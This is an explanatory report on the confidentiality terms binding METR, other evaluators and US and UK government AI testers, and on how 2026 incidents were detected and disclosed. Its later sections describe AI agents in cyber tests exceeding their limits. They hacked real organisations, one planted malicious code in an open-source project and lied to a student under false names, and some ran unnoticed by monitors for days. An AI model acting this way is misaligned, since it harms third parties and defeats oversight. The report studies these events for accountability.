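METR warns its staff about some slips that are easy to overlook. They shouldn't confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it has. They should be careful about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. Any comment they make on a developer must rest on public information alone. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official communication METR asks them to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no developer has anything close to being able to do a certain task.

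These precautions address a real threat. METR (2026) reported that in May attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The attackers failed, but METR treated the attempt as a near miss and spent more on security. An organisation with a few dozen staff that holds the secrets of several frontier developers is an attractive target. Codenames limit what a thief could learn from any one conversation.

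The same rules also prevent informal warnings. In many fields, a worried expert can tell a friend at another organisation, or a journalist off the record, that a company deserves a closer look. Suppose a METR researcher learns that playful-panda has broken into another company's server. The researcher can't discuss this with METR colleagues outside the project, and can speak to a regulator only on the basis of public information, which wouldn't reveal the break-in.

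Outsiders can't learn much from METR's silence either, because its staff keep quiet whether or not anything is wrong. METR's account of the policy mentions no exception for a researcher who sees something dangerous, though the full policy may contain one. Without an exception, the researcher's concern could become public only through an official METR publication, and what METR may publish depends on its contract with the developer.

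### Review and approval

A right of review lets a developer read and comment on a draft, and a right of approval lets it stop publication. OpenAI had both rights over METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each report opens with a note that METR worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had received sensitive information.

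The two reports describe the review in nearly identical footnotes. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and would not judge conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. In the Sol report, METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

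An informal understanding is least reliable when the stakes are high. If METR had concluded from the incidents OpenAI shared privately that Sol was dangerous, OpenAI could have ignored the understanding and used its rights under the contract. METR's assurance that it changed nothing is good evidence about the published reports, but not about whether a developer has ever blocked a report completely. There is no sign that OpenAI has done so, but an approval right combined with an NDA could keep such a case secret.

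A published conclusion can depend on confidential information. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the length of the longest software tasks that OpenAI's models might be able to complete six months later. The estimate depended on how long OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before release, which METR initially assumed was 60 days. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information that let it judge this more confidently, and METR concluded that its upper limit of 20 hours was justified. Readers still don't know how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones, which matters to anyone worried about internal use.

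### The terms of the four-company pilot

METR negotiated better terms for its four-company pilot, in which no participant could block the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before planned publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies still controlled their own non-public information and could have it redacted or made anonymous.

Anonymity can help the public learn about incidents, because a company may agree to disclose an event if nobody can tell where it happened. It also protects a company that was candid with METR from looking worse than one that shared less. But a regulator needs to know which company to question, and can't learn that from an anonymous account.

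Companies could also leave the pilot silently. METR wrote its private reports first, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about it before deciding whether to stay. Being able to leave silently probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for an exercise none of them had tried before, since a company that withdrew would not have to explain itself in public. But the companies with the worst findings have the strongest reason to leave, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out.

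The contracts do not explain everything that METR left out. To protect its working relationships, METR held back some unflattering claims and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. A reader who commented on METR's post concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," which seems right for METR. Changing a contract's publication clauses would not remove this pressure, although a guarantee of future access might reduce it.

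METR also did not get the better terms in all of its later work. OpenAI took part in the pilot, but it again had a right of approval when METR evaluated Sol a few months later. The table compares what METR has disclosed about four of its projects.

| Project | Could the developer stop publication? | What could the developer remove? | What METR told readers about the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Yes, for conclusions that depended on non-public information | Confidential information | OpenAI's right of approval and the informal understanding about its use |
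| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | No, but a company could leave before approving the use of its information | Any non-public information about itself | The exit option, and redactions that METR considered highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, as in November 2025 | Confidential information | The same as in November 2025 |
| Pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions | Any non-public information | Which important evidence it could and could not discuss |

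### How a redaction summary statement works

METR's redaction summary statements work a little like an auditor's opinion. A statement is clean if METR thinks nothing important is missing, and qualified if something is. In the pilot, METR stated that none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR decides what counts as "important", and admits that this judgement is subjective. In the pilot, companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR neither qualified the statement nor mentioned the removals elsewhere. This is reasonable if readers only want to know whether the conclusions are sound, but it makes the statement a poor guide for anyone trying to learn about incidents. METR already had 44 examples of agents misbehaving, so a 45th might not have affected its conclusions. If a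 company had removed that example, METR could still have made the statement without qualification.

METR took an earlier, less systematic approach in its August 2025 report on GPT-5. The report included a note on independence, but Sato listed the redactions separately, in answer to a question on LessWrong. Sato added that METR did not intend the report as formal oversight. The missing details of the assurance checklist mattered because METR had relied on OpenAI's answers.

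In its next report on an OpenAI model, METR summarised the company's assurances in a table. One was that OpenAI knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. METR stated that it had not verified any of the assurances and was assuming they were true. A summary with that warning is much more useful to readers than a statement that details are missing.

The statement about redactions at the top of the November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is heavily qualified. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used that right to tell readers how much had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The statement in the accompanying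 review of Anthropic's August risk report is simpler. METR says there that the review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

A table of missing evidence shows readers how much they have to take on trust, but it does not let them check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about what it showed overall, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

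Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature. An auditor needs standard claims to check and settled methods for checking them, and the study of loss-of-control risk has neither. Cotra concluded that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that outsiders can't inspect.

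This is a strong argument against the idea that an evaluator can look at the secrets and publish only a verdict. Anthropic's stated worry about helping its competitors is somewhat convincing for this assessment, because METR was studying whether AI progress was becoming dangerously fast, and publishing the evidence might have made it faster. The worry is much less convincing for incidents, because a company can usually describe what an agent did during a break-in without revealing how to train a better model.

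METR also comments on what developers remove from their own risk reports. METR (2025) found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified, on balance, the redactions to its pilot sabotage report, and that the public version marked them accurately. METR (2026) received five passages of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report that are missing from the public version.

Counting redactions can still give a false impression of openness, because a company has nothing to redact if it never puts the sensitive evidence in the report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on, but METR pointed out that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence.

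### The right to describe the terms

METR can warn its readers about approval rights and redactions only because its agreements allow it to. It secured the same right before its investigation at OpenAI. A few years ago another organisation worked without that right, which caused a small scandal.

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this until around the time in December when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had a record score on FrontierMath. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted on LessWrong that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.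 Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set for independent checks.

No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken the verbal agreement. But people who saw the o3 score in December could not take the relationship into account unless they already knew about it, and contributors could not make an informed choice about working on a project that OpenAI was paying for. The clause does not seem to have protected any trade secret, since OpenAI could have kept its unreleased model confidential and still let Epoch name its funder.

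METR is more open about its relationships. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, involved no company, so METR needed nobody's approval to publish them. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to reduce conflicts and discloses any that remain in the relevant report, as it did with the team member who had discussed a job at Anthropic.

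Press coverage can make evaluators' terms sound better than they are, even when the parties describe those terms. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto, and its headline said that Anthropic would not be able to silence them. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both reports can be accurate, as METR's heavily redacted November assessment showed.

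In the same announcement, Anthropic said it wants evaluators to be independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the equity condition more easily than the operational one, because its team works in Anthropic's offices on equipment that Anthropic supplies.

Apollo Research has published less about its terms than METR has. According to its norms, Apollo gives every new project the highest level of privacy by default. This is sensible for research on how models deceive people, but it means that anyone who wants to lower the level and make something public has to justify it. Apollo shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical and redacts it from its publications. It also refuses work that would misrepresent its results, which should rule out a contract that let a developer rewrite its findings.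 But Apollo does not explain in these norms whether developers may review, approve or block its reports, or whether it may tell readers that they did.

A common standard could spare evaluators from negotiating each of these rights separately. By November 2025, METR staff had contributed to two standards. METR describes the first, AEF-1, as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. The second, STREAM, covers what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons. Despite METR's work on AEF-1, OpenAI had a right of approval over the Sol report seven months later. A standard like AEF-1 would be most useful if developers wrote it into their contracts, because an evaluator could then insist on it without seeming to distrust a particular company.

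### Contracts that remain unpublished

Nearly everything known about these terms comes from summaries written by evaluators or developers. METR has not published the text of its NDAs with OpenAI, its agreements with the four companies in the pilot, or its agreement for the 2026 work at Anthropic. Apollo's and Irregular's contracts with developers are also unpublished, as are Anthropic's agreements with two newer evaluators, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

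Their reporting clauses are therefore unknown, and so are the answers to several basic questions:

- May the evaluator report an incident to a regulator without the developer's consent?
- Must it warn the developer first, and how long must it then wait?
- May it tell the public that the developer refused permission to publish something?
- Does the duty of confidentiality end when the incident becomes public, or when the project ends?
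- Can the developer sue an individual researcher, or only the organisation?

The contracts may allow evaluators to report incidents. Many commercial NDAs let a party disclose information when the law requires it, and some laws protect certain reports whatever a contract says. But a researcher who discovers something alarming and doesn't know whether reporting it would breach the contract will probably ask a lawyer before calling a regulator. That could take days, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage in less than three days.

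Such contracts are likely to become more common. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Developers could publish the clause on reporting incidents, which need not contain trade secrets, while keeping most of each contract private. Regulators and the evaluators' own staff would then know which evaluators were free to report incidents to regulators.

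## What government testers may not disclose

Like METR, the two government institutes test unreleased models under agreements with the developers. But their testers are also officials, who can lose their jobs for revealing a company's secrets and, in the United States, go to prison. Freedom-of-information law lets a government refuse requests for documents about the tests, and classification can keep results from anyone without a security clearance. In 2026 the White House also told the American center to stop publishing reports.

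A law that stops an official from publishing a finding may still let them share it with another agency or with a committee of Congress or Parliament. That may be enough for an incident such as a break-in, because an agency with the power to investigate can do more about it than most readers of a public report.

### American law on company secrets

The public cannot read the center's agreements with developers. *US to evaluate upcoming models* noted in May 2026 that the administration had not disclosed their details. The statutes behind the agreements are public and strict.

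The Trade Secrets Act (18 USC 1905) makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose certain business information learned at work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. It covers trade secrets and a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee must lose their job. A break-in by an AI agent might well count as information about the company's operations, even though it is not a trade secret.

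Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request federal records, but Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner doesn't have to show that release would cause it serious harm. A developer that hid an incident and then told the center about it in confidence would have a good claim to the exemption if a court accepted that the information was commercial.

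An agency may normally release a record even if an exemption allows it to withhold it. The Trade Secrets Act removes most of that choice for information covered by Exemption 4. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the Act covers at least everything Exemption 4 does, so an official needs some other legal authority to release the information.

Results that the center produces itself are harder to classify under these rules, because it did not obtain them from the company. The statute on cooperative research and development agreements, which NIST often signs with companies, may protect them. It forbids disclosure of a partner's confidential commercial information and lets the agency protect the results of joint work from disclosure for up to five years, if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. NIST used such agreements for its consortium on AI safety, but whether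 the center's testing agreements are of this kind is not publicly known.

None of this gives the executive branch a general right to keep secrets from Congress. FOIA has a clause stating that it does not authorize withholding information from Congress, though agencies usually apply that clause to the chambers and their committees, not to individual members. The Trade Secrets Act has no such clause.

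### What classification adds

The cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified. Budd (2026) pointed out in *CAISI Letter* that the order also lets the NSA director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A tester could therefore need the NSA's approval to discuss a result even with the model's developer.

The extent of the secrecy is disputed. *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed by the nonprofit Protect Democracy in a lawsuit over the August testing framework, argues that the order classifies only the method for deciding which models it covers. On this reading, the rules for early access and for choosing trusted partners are not classified.

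Classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company's own log of a break-in does not become classified just because a government tester learns of it, although the tester's report might be classified. The general order on classification, from 2009, also forbids officials to classify information to conceal a crime or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely tell whether officials have complied.

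### The halt to the American center's reports

The halt became public on 9 June 2026 in Amrith Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal story *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Unnamed sources told the Journal that administration officials had directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. The directive came amid concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The sources expected the center to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

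One of the officials who gave the directive was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, not the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) helps explain his influence. In October, it cited a report that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage the center. The administration was now planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

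The halt was partial. CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published its key findings. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. CAISI can test such models without the developer's help, so it has no confidential access to lose and few company secrets to protect. The administration had also told CAISI, in its AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate.

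Even these reports may now cover less. In a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, cited press reports that the center no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also asked why the center had removed documents about its testing agreements and why it had been "blocked from publishing model assessment reports". These claims also came from press reports, so his letter does not independently confirm the halt.

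The center appears to have published no report on an unreleased American model since the June story. This may be a smaller change than it sounds. The American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but the two evaluations that Senator Budd, a Republican, cited as examples of the center's public work were both of Chinese models from DeepSeek. Budd supported a larger role for the NSA but asked the White House to let the center publish where possible, because other researchers build on its findings.

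For American models, the halt seems to have outlasted its original reason. The Journal's sources described a pause while the order was being implemented, and the administration finished the testing framework in early August, which would have been a natural time to lift the halt. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published on 8 November, still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. The July assessments show that this was not true of the whole period since June. The administration has published neither the directive nor any notice that it has ended.

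No secrecy statute required this. The Trade Secrets Act would not stop the center from publishing a finding if the developer consented, but a White House instruction can. This administration or the next could withdraw the instruction in a day, without approval from Congress.

### An attempt to obtain the testing framework

The dispute over the August framework shows how slowly freedom-of-information law works even for a document that companies are expected to follow. Protect Democracy asked for the complete text in its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), dated 7 August. Its four requests also covered the framework's legal basis, the participating companies, and a separate government program for fixing software flaws.

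No agency had released a record by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The cyber office had replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, since the government had reportedly shown it to private companies, and asked for the records by the end of September.

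On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates also urged the president to publish the same document, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). It was still unpublished the next day, when CBS News reported on it. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay confidential, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

That month the two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement, but it did not lead to the framework's release. Around the end of October the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to Protect Democracy, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents. The framework does not appear to have become public since.

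A request for an incident record would probably have less chance of success. The framework is the government's own document, but an incident record would contain a company's information, so the agency could also cite Exemption 4 to refuse. The requester would also have to know enough about the incident to ask for the record.

### British law

Britain has no general equivalent of the Trade Secrets Act. A tester at the UK institute instead owes a duty of confidence to a developer that shares information privately, and must follow the Civil Service Code, which forbids officials to disclose official information without authority. An official can be dismissed for breaking the code, but breaking it is not in itself a crime. A court can excuse a breach of confidence if disclosure served the public interest, for instance by exposing serious wrongdoing. It is more likely to excuse an official who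 told a body able to act on the information than one who went to the press.

The institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Several exemptions could cover its work:

- Section 41 covers information obtained from someone else in confidence, if releasing it would let that person sue.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests.
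- Section 24 applies where secrecy is necessary to protect national security.
- Section 23 covers information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies.

Under sections 24 and 43, the department must weigh the public interest in releasing the information. Sections 23 and 41 contain no such test, although the public-interest defence to a breach of confidence has a similar effect under section 41. As in the United States, results that testers produce themselves are less clearly confidential than facts a company tells them. Section 43 could still cover those results if releasing them would harm the company's business. These exemptions let the department refuse a request but, unlike the American rules taken together, do not forbid it to publish.

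Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, officials can be imprisoned for up to two years for damaging disclosures about security and intelligence, defence or international relations, or for disclosures likely to help someone commit a crime. There is no public-interest defence. (The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, which dealt with spying.) The 1989 Act does not protect commercial secrets as such, but a description of how an AI agent broke into a network, if detailed enough to follow, might count as helping someone commit a crime. The Act also covers confidential information obtained from another country, so a British tester could face stricter rules for an incident they heard about from the American center than for one the developer told them about.

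In practice, the UK's AISI publishes more than its American counterpart. It says it publishes some of its results and withholds proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It has released a sabotage study and findings on Mythos, and in July 2026 it published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and mentioned similar internal tests from 2025. Some of its work is harder to release for reasons unrelated to any company. AISI says that mapping how a model could cause harm often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and their methods.

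The government has published broad memoranda with some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, but these do not give the detailed terms on which the institute receives unreleased models. No answer to an information request or parliamentary question appears to have disclosed those terms either. The public therefore does not know whether a developer can stop the institute from publishing a particular result.

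### A tester who learns of a breach

Suppose a government tester is measuring a new model's hacking abilities when one of the developer's engineers mentions that a month ago, during training, an agent broke into a hospital's network. The company closed the security gap and told nobody outside the company. The engineer spoke in confidence, and nothing about the incident is classified. The table shows what the tester could probably do.

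| Whom the tester tells | At the American center | At the UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Closed without the developer's consent or other legal authority. Disclosure may be a crime, and the center would also need to get past the White House's halt. | Closed to a tester acting alone. The institute could publish if its agreement allowed it or a strong public interest justified it. |
| Another agency | Probably open through the center's managers, for an official purpose, unless the agreement forbids it. | Open for the intelligence agencies. Less certain for regulators. |
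| Congress or Parliament | Probably open if a committee asks and the department cooperates. Uncertain for a tester acting alone. | Open if ministers approve. Risky for a tester acting alone. |

Telling another agency is the most promising route in both countries. The American center already works with several agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the NSA among its members. But the taskforce exists to study models' national security risks, and membership does not by itself show that the center may share everything a company tells it. It is unclear whether passing information to another agency counts as a disclosure under the Trade Secrets Act. Officials routinely exchange business information for government purposes, so a prosecution seems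 unlikely, but a developer could still complain that the center had broken their agreement.

Homeland Security includes CISA, which helps organisations respond to cyberattacks and would be an obvious agency to tell about the hospital. However, CISA is poorly equipped to handle such reports. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported in June 2026 that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

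British law is clearer about reports to the intelligence services. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give information to an intelligence service for use in its work, and doing so does not breach a duty of confidence. GCHQ is one of those services, and its National Cyber Security Centre helps victims of cyberattacks, so the tester could report the break-in to the centre even if the developer objected. The provision does not cover disclosures to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which would want to know if the agent had reached patients' records. The institute could argue that the public interest justified telling the regulator, but it would have to decide without knowing how a court would rule.

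The hospital is a private outsider under American law, and would be one in Britain too if it were privately run. Warning it directly would be a disclosure outside government, although it may need the information more urgently than any agency. The safest course would be for the tester's managers to ask the developer to warn the hospital, and to tell a cyber agency if the developer refused.

Going to the legislature is harder for a tester without their managers' support. British officials normally give evidence to parliamentary committees on behalf of ministers and under their direction. Parliamentary privilege protects what a witness tells a committee in formal proceedings, but it may not cover a private conversation with an MP. In the United States, a committee can demand answers from the Commerce Department, but it first has to suspect that something happened. A tester who wanted to alert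 it would have to rely on whistleblower law.

The American center's closer ties to the White House could make it easier to report an incident within the government. If a tester told their managers about the hospital, the news could quickly reach Cairncross, whose office can coordinate a response and has influence over developers. But the same office told the center to stop publishing and refused to release the framework, so the hospital might get help without the public learning what happened.

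## Incidents during evaluators' own tests

Outside evaluators run frontier models themselves, so an incident can begin in one of their own tests. The evaluator then has the logs and does not need a developer to tell it what happened. In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted against real people or organisations during tests by the UK AI Security Institute and tests built by the security company Irregular.

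### The UK institute's test in July

The institute was measuring how well agents could attack cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. To compare an existing range with a new one, it ran seven models on the two ranges 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking.

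In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol in one of its 35. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and reused.

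That agent had wrongly concluded that a real open-source project was connected to its task. It tried to get malicious code into the project, invented people to vouch for the code, and sent harmful messages to real developers. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code and warned the maintainer, who rejected the code (for details, see SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). The agent argued with Demir in public under two false names. Demir told Reuters he had taken the agent for a human "because it was clearly lying to me" (interview carried by Carrier Management, 2026).

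Demir must have given his warning before the institute stopped the runs, because the agent was still able to answer him. So a member of the public probably noticed the attack before the institute did. But like Hugging Face that same month, he could not tell whose agent it was.

### Harm, and what the result means for ordinary use

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. According to its technical report, which the programmer Willison (2026) excerpted on his blog, the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment where a suspicious outsider was testing its code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

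Ordinary customers cannot use the models in the configurations the institute tested, and the institute saw too few events to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Its own mistakes contributed to the incidents. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet or that they must not deceive people. However, agents also overstepped their limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The institute could not establish whether the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

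The result is therefore a poor guide to what a customer should expect from a chatbot. It is more relevant to internal use, where agents often have similar freedom. AISI makes the same point, and warns that agents in an "internal research or privileged-access setting" could cause harm by going beyond what they are authorised to do.

### From detection to publication

The institute took a week to go from its first alert to a public report:

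- **25 July:** The evaluation began. The unsanctioned actions took place between then and 28 July.
- **28 July:** In the morning, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff found the malicious code, declared an incident, stopped the runs and isolated the machines, all within about an hour.
- **Following days:** Staff reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading.
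- **3 August:** The institute told OpenAI, according to OpenAI (2026).
- **4 August:** The institute published its findings and a technical report. OpenAI published its own account the same day.

The institute also told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, before publication. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. SC Media reports that the institute also contacted Anthropic, the maintainer and Demir, but does not give dates. The institute does not mention ministers, who probably knew before publication because it is part of a government department, but it is unclear when they found out.

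OpenAI heard only a day before the public did, so it had little time to press for changes. The institute deserves credit for publishing a report that embarrassed it and named two of the companies it depends on for access.

The institute took much longer to notice the problem than to contain it. Agents had been active for up to three days, and the institute had no live monitoring designed for this evaluation. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the experiment good science and the disclosure the right decision, but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should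 have been running from the start.

AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review and was still settling the scope. METR does not appear to have published any findings from such a review. METR has the expertise, but it is not entirely disinterested, because AISI is one of its donors.

### The cases at Irregular

During Irregular's tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached the internet because the test environment was set up incorrectly, and then broke into real organisations. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been told that they had no internet access. In one scenario, the fictional company that the models had to attack had the same name as a real website.

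Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing its past tests. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic had identified the cases by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic told the public on 30 July.

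Irregular did not know about the error until this review. On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident. OpenAI says Irregular also told it about related incidents involving other developers. An outside evaluator had therefore shared news of other companies' incidents within days, but only with a customer. OpenAI made its own incident public on 4 August.

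Anthropic published its July post quickly and later revised its conclusions. The post described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It now thought Mythos 5 had been biased towards treating the real internet as simulated, and had acted recklessly. The July count was also too low, because the first search had missed the January case. A report within a week helps people who need to check their systems, but it is likely to need correcting.

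METR is to investigate all four cases under an initial eight-week agreement. It may read transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. OpenAI had given METR much less access in the Hugging Face investigation, which it limited to 18 days of activity. In a follow-up letter, Casar asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings in full.

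Meta's case reached the public through a leak. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited people familiar with the matter who said Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident (Fortune (2026)). Huo Jingnan, a radio reporter, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" (Huo (2026)). There is no public evidence that Meta was already preparing to disclose the case, though it may have been.

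Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta two days after its disclosure, which she dates to 5 August. She asked for details that Meta had apparently not made public: when and how it first detected the activity, when it notified the affected organisation, and whether it had told any federal agency.

Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents* later in August and said it had waited for its customers to comment publicly first "out of respect for their respective processes". The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Irregular had already declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular's post did not give a total number of incidents. It traced the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic had written that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer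 scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

Irregular explains why it missed the problem. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a long run, and ordinary monitoring tools flag the many legitimate simulated attacks in a hacking test's logs as suspicious. That would make the transcripts hard to search. But the British institute caught its incident by watching network traffic, which should be easier in a test that isn't supposed to connect to the internet, because any outside connection is a warning sign.

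### METR's scan of its own evaluations

METR wrote on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a more detailed update soon, but did not say how many transcripts it had scanned or how. METR's result is encouraging but provisional, because Anthropic's first search missed a case.

The same post shows that METR can be slow to publish its own bad news. The thieves who took its API key in March used free credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. METR alerted the developer concerned but did not publish its account until about five months after the theft. Before publishing, it showed the post to several AI companies and made minor changes to the wording. There was less reason to hurry than in the British case, because METR found no sign that the thieves had reached sensitive data.

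### How long disclosure took

| Case | When it happened | Who detected it | Who disclosed it | Time from detection to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's test | 25 to 28 July | The institute, on 28 July | The institute, on 4 August | 7 days |
| Anthropic's first three cases at Irregular | The earliest in April | Anthropic, by 24 July | Anthropic, on 30 July | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth case at Irregular | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, in September | Probably a few weeks |
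| OpenAI's case at Irregular | Not public | Irregular, by 29 July | OpenAI, on 4 August | At least 6 days |
| Meta's case at Irregular | Not public | Not public | The Information, then Meta, on 5 August | Unknown |

In Anthropic's cases, nearly all the delay came before anyone noticed the incidents. The January incident went undetected for about seven months, so a rule requiring disclosure within a week of detection would have made almost no difference. Regular searches of old transcripts would have helped more.

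The timing of these disclosures is also unusual, since most came within a week of each other, soon after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic says that announcement prompted its search. The announcement probably also made it easier to admit an incident, because no company would be the only one in the news. An evaluator or developer that discovered an incident when no others were in the news might not disclose it as quickly.

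### Reporting an incident that belongs to someone else

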